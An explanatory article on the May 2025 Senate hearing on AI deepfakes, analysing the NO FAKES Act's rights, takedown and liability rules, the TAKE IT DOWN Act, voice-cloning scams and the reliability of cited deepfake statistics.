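# The Senate Hearing "The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly: AI-Generated Deepfakes in 2025" and the NO FAKES Act

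## What led to the hearing of 21 May 2025

"The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly: AI-Generated Deepfakes in 2025" was a United States Senate hearing on AI copies of people's voices and faces. A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing on 21 May 2025 in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building in Washington. Much of the hearing concerned the NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act), a bill that would give every person a federal right over digital replicas of themselves. "Digital replica" is the bill's term for a computer-generated, highly realistic and recognisable copy of a voice or visual likeness.

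The session ran from 2:34 to 3:52 p.m. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), lists six senators as present: Republicans Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee (the chair), Josh Hawley, Thom Tillis and Ashley Moody, and Democrats Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota (the ranking member, or senior Democrat) and Chris Coons of Delaware. Blackburn, Klobuchar, Coons and Tillis were the bill's original sponsors. Of the other two, only Hawley asked questions.

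Five witnesses testified. Martina McBride, a country singer from Nashville, went first. Mitch Glazier runs the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the record labels. Christen Price is senior legal counsel at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a nonprofit that represents survivors in lawsuits. Justin Brookman directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, and Suzana Carlos is head of music policy at YouTube, which Google owns.

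### Copying a voice or a face

Voice cloning generates new speech or singing in a particular person's voice from a recording of it. Developers typically begin by training a model on speech from many people. The model learns what voices have in common, such as how written words turn into sounds and how a question rises at the end. It also learns to represent the differences between speakers (pitch, timbre, accent) as a set of numbers. A user then supplies a clip of the target, and the software works out the numbers for that voice and uses them to speak whatever text the user types. For a song, someone can sing the part first, and the software keeps the tune and timing while replacing the singer's timbre with the target's. Face cloning works in much the same way. A model already trained on how heads turn and mouths move needs only a picture or two to determine whose face to draw.

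Because the software can already produce speech, it needs only a short public recording to copy a particular person's voice. Klobuchar told the hearing that cloning a voice takes only a few seconds of audio. A union leader had told the Senate the same a year earlier, adding that a single photograph is enough to copy a face. Neither cited a test. Longer, cleaner samples generally give better copies, but most people who have posted a video with sound have already published a usable sample.

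### What the law did not cover

In April 2023, someone released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd without their knowledge. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office's study of digital replicas, reports that the song drew over fifteen million views on social media and 600,000 listens on Spotify.

Copyright offered little protection against voice cloning. It protects works such as recordings, photographs and films. If a cloner copies existing recordings, their owner, often the label in pop music, may have a claim over the copying. But a federal appeals court held in 1988, in the singer Bette Midler's case against Ford, that "a voice is not copyrightable", because its sounds are not fixed in the way a work is. The Copyright Office concluded that a replica of someone's voice or image alone does not infringe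 copyright.

The closest thing to a remedy is the right of publicity, a right to control commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. It is a matter of state law and varies widely. Alaska, Kansas, Maryland and North Carolina have no such right. Arizona's statute covers only soldiers, and Texas's covers only people who have died. After death, the right lasts 20 years in Virginia, 100 years in Indiana, and as long as someone keeps exploiting it in Tennessee. In many states it covers only commercial uses such as advertising. Other laws offer some protection, but each is limited. A false light privacy claim requires a portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and federal trademark law requires commercial use and a likelihood of confusion.

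The famous song is a rather weak illustration of the gap. Jennifer Rothman, a legal scholar who specialises in the right of publicity, told the Copyright Office that Drake and The Weeknd each had a straightforward lawsuit under state law, provided they could establish jurisdiction. A better example is the experience of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In 2023, while his members were voting on a contract he had negotiated, an unknown person posted a deepfake of him urging them to reject it. Nobody was selling anything, so a right limited to commercial use would not have helped him. He also had no right to make a platform take the video down, which probably matters more to most victims than the right to sue.

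### From discussion draft to second bill

Coons opened a hearing on AI and copyright in July 2023 by playing a song in a cloned Frank Sinatra voice, made with the rights holders' permission. All four senators who later sponsored the NO FAKES Act attended (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023). On 11 October 2023 they circulated a discussion draft of the Act for comment, before formally introducing it. The draft covered replicas "nearly indistinguishable" from the real person. Anyone who produced an unauthorised replica would have been liable, as would any platform that hosted one knowing that the person had not agreed to it.

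Tennessee passed its Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act in March 2024, while the Senate draft of NO FAKES was out for comment. The Act extended the state's right of publicity to simulated voices and widened it beyond advertising to any unauthorised publishing, performing or distribution. At the 2025 hearing Blackburn called this law the "first generation" of NO FAKES, although the Senate draft is five months older. The House was then considering a ten-year halt to state regulation of AI. Blackburn used the Tennessee law to argue that Congress could not stop such state laws until it had passed a federal one to replace them, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*.

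The Senate's intellectual property subcommittee, which Coons then chaired, held a hearing on the draft on 30 April 2024. He listed the questions still open: whether the bill should require platforms to remove material after a valid complaint (notice and takedown), whether it exempted enough protected speech, whether a term of 70 years after death was too long, whether federal law should displace state law (preemption), and whether people with little money could enforce the right. He hoped to introduce a bill the following month but did not do so until July.

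The Copyright Office published its study that same month and recommended a federal law. About a thousand people and organisations had answered its questions, and most wanted new legislation, though they were not a random sample. The Office agreed with the senators on the main point, that everybody should have the right, not just the famous. It wanted liability for distributing a replica, not for making one, and only if the distributor actually knew that it was a replica and unauthorised.

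The Office disagreed with much of the April testimony on two points. It proposed a federal minimum that states could add to, whereas the film studios, the streaming services and the panel's free-speech scholar had asked for preemption, so that one rule would apply everywhere. Like Crabtree-Ireland, it also preferred to let courts weigh free speech case by case rather than exempt whole categories such as parody or news. The studios had wanted the exemptions because a producer deciding whether to spend tens of millions of dollars on a film about real people wants to know beforehand whether it is legal.

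The first bill expired at the end of that Congress. The sponsors introduced a second in April 2025, as S. 1367 in the Senate and H.R. 2794 in the House. They announced it at a press conference with the Recording Academy (2025), the body behind the Grammy awards, and representatives of YouTube, the RIAA, SAG-AFTRA, Warner Music and the Motion Picture Association. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI and IBM also supported it. Coons took the support of YouTube, which Google owns, as proof that other platforms could handle the bill's obligations too. Rothman (2025), in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, interpreted that support less favorably. The bill had grown to 39 pages, and more than ten of the new pages covered an immunity and takedown process that would largely insulate companies like Google from liability. Both accounts are plausible, since the bill offers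 platforms protection from liability in exchange for taking on obligations.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Two days before the hearing, on 19 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed a narrower law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual images of a person, real or AI-made, shared without that person's consent. Klobuchar had sponsored it with the Texas Republican Ted Cruz. In the previous Congress, Cruz had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. Cory Booker of New Jersey objected and gave no explanation, according to Cruz's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’ Blocked*. The bill cleared Congress on 28 April 2025.

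The law has a criminal half and a platform half. Under the text of the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), it is a crime to knowingly publish such an image online. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show all of the following:

- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
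- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the victim is under 18, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. The law covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image.

The Act's platform rules apply to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' own material, and to sites that regularly publish this kind of imagery. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The victim, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. A platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable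 for doing so, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The Act does not provide for a counter-notice, a formal reply in which the uploader can argue for restoring the material, so a cautious company has a strong reason to remove an image before checking the claim.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, is responsible for enforcement. The criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare before their duties began on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints site that month and warned of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation.

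Glazier called the new law "an incredible model" for NO FAKES, and other witnesses described the two as complementary. But on 21 May 2025 no platform yet had to process removal requests under the new law, so nobody could know whether the 48-hour rule worked or how much lawful material platforms would remove because of it. The Act covers only intimate images, so it does not address most of the hearing's subject, including cloned voices in scam calls and fake songs. It also does not create a private right of action, so the person harmed cannot sue under it.

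### Two panels, a year apart

Coons had promised that the witnesses at the April 2024 hearing would include people who supported, questioned and opposed the draft, and the opening statements in Iyer (2024), in *Transcript*, show that they did. Three of the six witnesses argued for legislation: Crabtree-Ireland, the singer FKA twigs, and Robert Kyncl, the head of Warner Music. The other three raised serious objections to the draft.

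Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, told the senators that the draft was overbroad, vague and, as written, inconsistent with the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Her written statement (Ramsey, 2024, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*) attributes these problems to the draft's use of a single legal claim for several different harms. Congress may restrict fraud and obscenity fairly freely because the Constitution does not protect them, but it does protect non-deceptive replicas in films or political messages, so a law restricting those must be narrowly drawn. She therefore wanted separate claims for deceptive impersonation, sexual deepfakes and the replacement of a performer, each with its own exceptions.

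Ben Sheffner of the Motion Picture Association pointed to *Forrest Gump*, the 1994 film in which Tom Hanks's character talks with dead presidents. He said the filmmakers did not need consent from the presidents' heirs, and that a law requiring it would let heirs censor portrayals they disliked. He also asked whether existing law already covered many of the harms. Graham Davies of the Digital Media Association (DiMA), which represents music streaming services, complained that the draft punished "good and bad actors alike". None of the three rejected all legislation, and Ramsey thought a revised version could survive in court.

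No witness spoke against the bill in 2025. McBride, Glazier, Price and Carlos endorsed it. Brookman took no position on it aloud and spoke about scams, the makers of cloning tools and the FTC's shortage of staff. Coons, a sponsor, asked Carlos, a supporter, the only direct question about the risk to lawful speech.

The sponsors had resolved some of the earlier criticism. The studios now supported the bill, and it included the takedown procedure that Ramsey, among others, had requested. But she had also called a counter-notice essential, and Davies was still asking for one on the day of the hearing. He was not on the panel this time but sent a letter, which Klobuchar placed in the record and the Senate Judiciary Committee printed in a separate *Addendum to The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025). He welcomed the changes made for sites like YouTube, where users upload most of the material.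 He objected that the bill's safe harbour, which protects platforms from liability if they follow set procedures, did not cover songs that labels and distributors deliver to streaming services. Carlos, who sits on DiMA's board, told the senators that the bill struck an appropriate balance.

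## How the NO FAKES Act would have worked as it stood at the hearing

S. 1367, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* (2025), treated a person's control over digital replicas of themselves as a property right. Anyone who made a replica public without permission could be sued. Much of the text covers exceptions to that rule and the duties of platforms whose users upload replicas.

### What the right covered and who held it

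A digital replica had to be highly realistic and recognisable. It also had to show either a performance that never took place or a real one altered so far that its "fundamental character" changed. Sampling, remixing and remastering did not count if the copyright holder had authorised them. Labelling a video as AI-made was no defence, so a person could object even to a replica that every viewer knew was fake. In a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed, Graham Davies of the streaming association DiMA asked for the definition to cover only replicas that a reasonable person would believe were of that individual and nobody else.

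A living person could license the right but not sell it. A record label with a singer under exclusive contract could also send takedown notices and sue over replicas of that singer's voice.

After a death, the heirs would have kept the right for ten years. They could then have renewed it five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, but only if they had made authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. Rothman objected that this favours families who use a dead relative's voice or likeness over families who would rather not. She also pointed out that the right would form part of the taxable estate, which could force some heirs to commercialise it.

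### Licences and consent

Glazier told the subcommittee that the bill set safeguards for contracts in which people license their voices. A living adult's licence could last at most ten years and had to be written and signed, with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A child's licence could last at most five years, needed a court's approval, and ended when the child turned eighteen. Union agreements that dealt with digital replicas were exempt from all of these limits.

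Rothman found several gaps in the bill's licensing rules. An "authorized representative" could sign a licence, so a manager could license a singer's voice without the singer knowing. If a court accepted "in audio-visual works" as a reasonably specific description of the use, the replica could be used almost anywhere, including in pornography, and the law would treat the person as having agreed. A company could also keep using a replica made under a licence after the licence ended, as long as it kept to the original terms. The ten-year limit on licences therefore did little to restrict replicas that already existed, and neither did the rule that a child's licence ended at eighteen.

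Hawley also raised consent, asking Carlos whether artists who upload music to YouTube have agreed to let Google train AI on it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, she answered that YouTube shares data "in accordance with our agreements", which include the terms of service that every user accepts. The bill did not regulate training, which is different from licensing a replica. But Rothman feared that ordinary people would license their replicas in the same way, by agreeing to online terms they had not read.

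The signature requirement offers less protection than it appears to, because American law generally accepts electronic signatures. The requirement to describe the uses would probably defeat a vague clause in a platform's terms, but it would be less effective against a clause that named a particular use deep in those terms. Rothman proposed requiring the person's own approval and, ideally, a lawyer's involvement. Glazier (2025), in *Statement of Mitch Glazier*, promised licensing "only with real and meaningful consent", but the bill left most of that to the courts.

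### Who was liable, and what was exempt

The bill would have made it unlawful to make an unauthorised replica available to the public, but not to create one and keep it private. The sponsors' summary, in the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar's *Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn, and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, nevertheless referred to people who "produce" one. The bill would also have covered distributing tools, but only if they were designed primarily to copy specific people without permission, were marketed for that purpose, or had little other commercial use. It would not usually have covered a general-purpose voice generator. Carlos (2025), in *Written Testimony of Suzana Carlos*, defended this limit by arguing that many tools have both lawful and unlawful uses.

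An individual or an ordinary company would have been liable only if it knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. A platform would have been liable only after it received a valid notice or a court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one.

The exemptions followed the categories that the film studios had asked for in 2024:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the replica is relevant;
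- documentaries and historical or biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression of being an authentic recording of the person;
- "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, if consistent with the public interest;
- fleeting or negligible uses;
- advertisements for any of these.

None of them applied to sexually explicit replicas. Authors Alliance, a group that represents writers, asked in its critique *NO FAKES 2025* (2025) who would decide what is "bona fide". Platforms would nearly always decide first, though a court would make the final decision.

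### A cloned song, from notice to damages

Suppose someone posts a song in a singer's cloned voice to a video platform, and other users repost it until there are 200 copies. The singer or her label sends a signed notice to the agent the platform has registered with the Copyright Office. The notice identifies her, gives the material's location and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. She would be wise to list all 200 addresses, because the platform's duty to find further copies applied only to later uploads.

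The platform then had to remove the song "as soon as is technically and practically feasible" and take reasonable steps to tell her and the uploaders. The bill set no fixed deadline, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a limit of 48 hours. When Blackburn asked Carlos whether YouTube's existing process took hours or days, Carlos did not know.

Under the next requirement, staydown, the platform had to compute a digital fingerprint of the song (an identifier calculated from the file) and block later uploads that matched it. The simplest kind is a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, so a reposter could defeat it by trimming half a second. Catching altered copies requires software that compares the sound itself, such as YouTube's copyright system, Content ID. The bill let each platform choose its method, as long as the method was effectively certain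 not to confuse one piece of material with another. A new song in the same cloned voice would have a new fingerprint and need a new notice.

A platform that did all this owed the singer nothing. Otherwise, it could be sued and could not rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most claims over their users' posts, because the bill's terms made it an intellectual property law. The table gives the fixed damages for the example, assuming a court treats all 200 copies as one work.

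| Defendant | Rule in the bill | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual who knowingly posted the song | $5,000 per work | $5,000 |
| Platform that removed it and kept it down | Safe harbour | $0 |
| Platform that made a good-faith effort but fell short | $25,000 per work | $25,000 |
| Platform that made no good-faith effort | $5,000 per copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 (200 × $5,000 is $1 million, which exceeds the cap) |

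A platform in the last row would reach the cap at 150 copies. It might reach it with far fewer, because the rule also counts displays and transmissions, so 150 plays of a single copy could be enough. A video platform would fall into that row if it failed to register an agent. The singer could instead claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits if that total was higher, and a court could add punitive damages for wilful violations.

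Glazier supported the design because its first steps would let a victim get a fake removed without hiring a lawyer. He valued staydown because artists would otherwise have to keep sending notices as users reposted the same file. He wanted lawsuits mainly where a platform had more knowledge and control, such as when its own employee uploaded the fake. The safe harbour excluded employees' uploads, but even then a platform was liable only once it had notice.

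Price emphasized the lawsuits more, arguing that letting victims sue, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not do, would deter abusers more effectively. In *Written Testimony*, Price (2025) added that the victim of a deepfake the Act does not cover, such as a humiliating but non-sexual one, had no way to make a website remove it. This second argument seems stronger, because Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told the subcommittee that two-thirds of the states already had bans on sexual deepfakes that let victims sue.

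At $5,000 per work, few people would sue an individual if they had to pay their own lawyer. The bill therefore made a losing defendant pay the victim's reasonable legal fees. It also let a victim identify an anonymous uploader through a subpoena, which she could get by submitting a copy of her notice and a sworn declaration. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that a court clerk would issue the subpoena without a judge's approval or any proof, so people could use it to unmask their critics. EFF had seen similar abuse in copyright cases.

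### Would platforms have removed lawful speech?

Coons himself raised the main objection with Carlos, that platforms might remove too much because they feared lawsuits. She replied that the bill's exemptions for parody, satire and newsworthiness were one reason YouTube felt comfortable endorsing it.

Her answer addresses which replicas are lawful, but the objection is about what a platform does when it is unsure. A platform that removed a video after a notice would have owed nothing, even if the video was a lawful parody, while one that kept the video up would have owed at least $25,000 if a court later found it unlawful. The bill limited liability to actual damages for a platform that had a registered agent and an objectively reasonable belief that the material was not a digital replica. But a parody in a realistic cloned voice is a digital replica, so a platform that reasonably but mistakenly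 judged it exempt would not have qualified for the reduction.

YouTube weighs public interest and newsworthiness when it handles privacy complaints, according to Carlos's written testimony, so it might have kept reviewing notices carefully. But under its voluntary policy, each mistake does not cost it $25,000.

In July 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and seven other groups made the same objection in a letter to the committee's leaders (CDT, 2025). Their example was an AI-generated image that Donald Trump posted during the 2024 campaign, which appeared to show Kamala Harris addressing an arena in front of a hammer and sickle. They thought the bill could let Harris have the image removed and kept down. They overstated the bill's reach by adding that any member of the public could demand this, since only the right holder, an authorised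 representative or someone else entitled to sue could send a notice.

The groups were right about a subtler problem with the bill's penalty of $25,000 or more for knowingly false notices. The bill counted a notice as knowingly false if the sender had not reviewed the material in good faith, but that review only had to establish whether the material was a digital replica. Harris could have met this requirement by honestly reviewing the post and correctly concluding that it was an unauthorised replica of her, without ever considering whether it was satire.

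An uploader whose lawful post was removed had a poor remedy. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law on which the bill's takedown process was modelled, the uploader can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material unless the complainant goes to court. S. 1367 had no counter-notice. The uploader instead had to sue the sender of the notice within 14 days, alleging that the notice was false or deceptive, and even then the platform could restore the post without liability but did not have to. Hardly anyone would start a federal lawsuit over a satirical video. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes the counter-notice that the sponsors added in 2026, evidently because they saw the problem.

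The critics had the stronger argument about the removal of lawful replicas, although no data could show how often platforms would have removed them, because the bill had not become law. The nearest evidence comes from copyright. *The Real Costs of the NO FAKES Act* (2025), published by the technology trade association CCIA, cites one company's finding that abusive requests had targeted over 6% of the videos reported through its public copyright form in 2024. That is a minority, but the DMCA has a counter-notice process to correct such errors.

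### What fingerprinting would cost

CCIA's cost estimate is less convincing. CCIA imagined a start-up with 10 million files and a million new uploads a month. At five cents a file, fingerprinting would cost $500,000 for the existing files and $600,000 a year for the new ones. CCIA also assumed that one upload in 200 would draw a notice and that each notice would cost $9 in staff time, adding $540,000 a year. The first-year total is $1.64 million, or 19% of the $8.7 million that an average early funding round raises.

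The estimate should exclude the $500,000, because staydown applied only to material uploaded after a notice. The rate of notices is a guess that heavily affects the result. At one notice per 10,000 uploads, handling them would cost about $11,000 a year. The five-cent price is an upper figure that CCIA took from a 2017 filing by a vendor of recognition software. Plain hashing is far cheaper, but it would give victims much weaker protection. YouTube has run Content ID since 2007, so it would have had less to build than a new competitor. This is why EFF thought it was no coincidence that some of the largest companies accepted the bill.

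EFF's *NO FAKES Act* (2025) warned that a duty to remove "all instances" would push platforms towards filters like Content ID. The bill was narrower, requiring a match to one specific piece of material. But even an accurate filter cannot judge context. A fake clip that a journalist reposts unchanged to warn people about it has the same fingerprint as the original upload.

### The streaming services' objection

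Davies complained about the lack of a safe harbour for songs from labels and distributors, which supply nearly all the music on services like his members'. Such a service would still have been liable only if it had notice or knowledge, but prompt removal would not have guaranteed it immunity. Davies argued that nobody can check tens of millions of recordings by hand, and that only the supplier knows what went into a song. He asked for a safe harbour for all legitimate services that follow a takedown procedure. This seems reasonable for songs from ordinary distributors, though it would also give streaming services less reason to choose their suppliers carefully.

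He also objected that a music service would take on the full staydown duty if it accepted even a little material from users, such as an artist's new album cover. Other services with only incidental uploads would not have that duty. The Library Copyright Alliance (2025) had a related concern about the burden on libraries that host material for their users.

### One national rule?

The bill would have replaced only part of the "patchwork of inconsistent legal frameworks" that Carlos told the senators it would replace. It displaced state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but preserved the state statutes and common law that already covered digital replicas on 2 January 2025. States could also have kept passing laws about sexually explicit and election-related replicas. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would have survived. Holland & Knight (2026) reached the same conclusion about the 2026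 bill, which keeps the same cut-off date.

Rothman also thought the boundary was unclear. Many older privacy and publicity laws can apply to deepfakes without mentioning them, and she could not tell whether they counted as laws "regarding a digital replica". She also saw a possible constitutional problem in giving states that legislated early, like Tennessee and California, more authority than states that waited. YouTube would have faced a federal rule on top of the existing state ones, with limits on how many more the states could add.

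## What the witnesses said about cloned voices, fraud and sexual deepfakes

Martina McBride told the subcommittee that one of her fans had sold their house and sent the money to an impostor, believing they were talking to her. She told this story only when Coons asked why the bill mattered to artists and their fans. *Statement of Martina McBride* (McBride, 2025) describes cloned voices that defraud families in general terms.

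The record does not show whether the impostor used AI. McBride did not say when the fraud happened or whether the fan ever heard a voice, and no senator asked. Impostors used typed messages and stolen photographs to pose as celebrities long before voice cloning. Even if the impostor did use AI, the NO FAKES Act might not have helped this fan, because it covered replicas made available to the public, and one used in a private conversation arguably was not. The impostor's conduct was also already illegal as fraud.

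McBride also distinguished between established and new artists. After more than thirty years in the business, she said, she had the luxury of worrying more about her reputation than her livelihood. Her song "Independence Day" has encouraged some listeners to leave abusive partners, and she feared that someone would use her voice in a song that justified abuse. New artists have to worry about income as well, while still showing audiences who they are and what they stand for. The distinction seems right, since listeners who barely know a singer have little to compare a fake with. But no new artist testified, and McBride did not name one who had lost work to a clone.

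### Scam calls

*Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025) described the "grandparent scam", in which a caller poses as a relative who has crashed a car or landed in jail and needs money at once. In February 2024 Consumer Reports asked people across the country whether they had received calls that mimicked a familiar voice. A member in Massachusetts who had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence fell for a caller who sounded like a nephew. A member in New York went to the bank for $5,000 and did not believe the teller who said it was a scam.

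These accounts are good evidence that the scam works, but weak evidence of AI's role in it. Consumer Reports had asked for such stories, so they cannot show how common the calls are. A frightened grandparent can mistake a stranger for a grandson, and the scam relied on this before voice cloning existed. Without recordings, nobody can tell which callers used a clone. Klobuchar's example, a call to her state director's husband that seemed to come from their child in the Marines, has the same weakness.

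Brookman also cited press reports of larger losses. The managing director of a British energy company wired $240,000 to Hungary because he thought he was speaking to his boss. Another person reportedly lost $690,000 after watching a deepfake of Elon Musk endorse an investment.

Brookman cited research which found that generative AI cut the cost of writing a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents. If one recipient in a thousand fell for it, the cost per victim would drop from $4,600 to $120, making it worthwhile to target many more people. Cheap voice cloning could have the same effect on phone scams, though he gave no figures for those.

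### The test of six cloning services

Brookman's best evidence was a test that Consumer Reports published in March 2025. The researchers chose six free or cheap voice-cloning services with varying safeguards. They tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice on each one from publicly available audio, and four of the services let them do it easily.

| Service | Check that the speaker had consented | Details required from the customer |
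|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box or similar | More than a name and email address |
| Speechify | Tick a box or similar | Name, email address or both |
| PlayHT | Tick a box or similar | Name, email address or both |
| Lovo | Tick a box or similar | Name, email address or both |
| Resemble AI | Spoken recording | More than a name and email address |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Name, email address or both |

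The headline result understates the problem. NBC Miami reported that Consumer Reports also got around Resemble AI's check easily, and that only Descript's was somewhat effective. But Descript was among the services that asked for little identification, so anyone who got past its check would be hard to trace.

The test covered six services chosen for their variety, so it cannot show what share of the market lacks safeguards. It measured how easy it was to make a clone, but not whether the clone would fool the employee's family. A determined scammer could also avoid these companies by running open-source software. Still, people do misuse the commercial services. Brookman noted that a political consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs to clone Joe Biden's voice for a robocall that discouraged voting in New Hampshire's primary.

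Consumer Reports wanted companies to make the speaker read a unique script aloud before cloning a voice. It also wanted them to collect credit card details, watermark the audio, offer a tool to detect their own output, block clones of prominent people and refuse to generate phrases common in scams. The script is the most direct of these safeguards, and reading it takes an honest customer a minute at most. But it would exclude some of the people the technology helps most. Blackburn opened the hearing by praising AI for restoring the voice of Randy Travis, a country singer whose speech is very limited after a stroke. A company would need another way to confirm consent from someone like him.

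### What Brookman wanted Congress to do

Brookman proposed seven remedies, most of which went well beyond the NO FAKES Act:

- more staff and stronger powers for the FTC;
- clearer duties for the makers of AI tools and for platforms;
- visible labels and hidden watermarks on AI-generated material;
- privacy laws that limit how much personal data companies collect, because scammers use it to make their stories convincing;
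- protection and rewards for whistleblowers in technology companies;
- public education and better detection tools;
- no federal moratorium on state AI laws.

The FTC had 1,221 staff for both consumer protection and competition, down from 1,746 in 1979, and its chairman expected further cuts. The agency also cannot fine companies for most violations of its main consumer protection law. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited its power to recover victims' money, so a scammer it catches may keep the proceeds.

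Brookman thought existing law might already cover careless cloning services. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. He compared the cloning services with Qchex, a website the FTC successfully sued for letting customers create cheques for any bank account number without reasonable checks that they controlled the account. By the same reasoning, a service that clones any voice without checking whose it is could be acting unfairly. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* says only that products with minimal safeguards "may" break the law. That is a safer claim, because Brookman cited no case against a voice-cloning company.

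He weakened the argument by overstating it. His written statement says that voice cloning has "many legitimate uses", including film dubbing and narration, but later groups the companies in the test with products likely to be used mainly for harm. He offered no data on how customers use the companies' products. The Section 5 argument does not depend on that claim, because a cheap consent check could be worth requiring even if most customers are honest.

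The NO FAKES Act would have done little about these services, because it largely exempted tools with other commercial uses. Brookman thought the exemption was too broad.

### Where the figures on sexual deepfakes came from

Price testified that 98% of all deepfake videos are pornographic, that 99% of the people targeted are women, and that deepfake pornography increased by 464% between 2022 and 2023. In footnotes to the written testimony, Price attributed all three figures to *2023 State of Deepfakes*, a report by Home Security Heroes, also known as Security Hero. Euronews (2023) described the publisher as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud.

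Its analysts studied 95,820 deepfake videos, 85 channels and more than 100 websites linked to deepfakes, according to FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish fact-checking service. The 98% therefore depends heavily on where they looked, and it is a poor guide to how much of the overall deepfake problem is sexual. Many sites devoted to deepfakes are pornography sites. A fake advertisement on Facebook is much less likely to turn up in such a search, and a cloned voice on the phone is not a video.

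An earlier study by the detection company Deeptrace, now Sensity, found in 2019 that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic and that all the pornographic ones showed women. It used a similar method to *State of Deepfakes*, so it does not correct for that report's blind spot. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), an academic paper, repeats the 98% figure from *State of Deepfakes* and so adds no independent support.

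The 99% figure is more convincing, because it concerns only pornographic deepfakes and the analysts searched the sites that specialise in them. The percentage may be somewhat different for images that pupils make of classmates and share in private chats, though the school cases Price described also mostly involved girls.

The 464% figure is the weakest of the three. Brookman's written statement cites an analysis, reported by *Wired*, that found at least 244,625 videos on the leading deepfake pornography sites. Users had added 113,000 of them in 2023, 54% more than the year before. Home Security Heroes counted fewer than 113,000 deepfakes of all kinds, so it must have missed a great many, and a growth rate based on such incomplete coverage is unreliable. The 54% figure is probably closer to the truth. The senators had both figures, but nobody asked about the difference.

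Price's individual cases are better evidence of harm than her percentages. A family friend put Molly Kelley of Minnesota and 84 other women into deepfake pornography. Kelley's social media accounts had never been public. Brooke Currey was a junior in high school when a boy she had never met made a sexual deepfake from her Instagram photo and circulated it on Snapchat. Two years later, she still had not been able to get every copy removed. Bree Smith, a television meteorologist in Nashville, left her job after scammers used sexual deepfakes of her to solicit money. These cases show why removing one copy is often not enough, though they do not show how common the abuse is.

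Price also wrote that MrDeepFakes, the most prominent site of this kind, closed after Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The order of events is right, but according to the CBS headline in her footnote, the site closed because a service provider had withdrawn its support.

### What the 1,325% counted

Blackburn told the hearing that reports involving generative AI rose by 1,325% from 2023 to 2024. The figure came from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation. The percentage is correct, as reports rose from 4,700 to 67,000. But NCMEC began tracking this category only in January 2023, so part of the increase may come from companies learning to flag it.

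A report is a tip from the public or a company, not a confirmed image or victim. It does not have to involve an AI-generated image, because NCMEC also includes chats and other activity in which generative AI was "connected to the exploitation in some way".

This became a serious problem with the 2025 figure, which rose to 1.5 million. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of those reports after checking billions of pieces of public content, gathered to train AI models, for known abuse material. Amazon removed 1,098,047 possible matches before training. Human reviewers later found that 99.6% were false positives and confirmed only 4,376. Even the confirmed matches were not evidence that someone had used AI to make abuse images, because they counted as AI-related only on the grounds that Amazon found them while preparing to train AI.

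Stanford's Center for Internet and Society traced how this had misled the public. NCMEC received 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon. *The New York Times* presented the total as an explosion of AI-produced abuse material, and other outlets repeated that account for six months.

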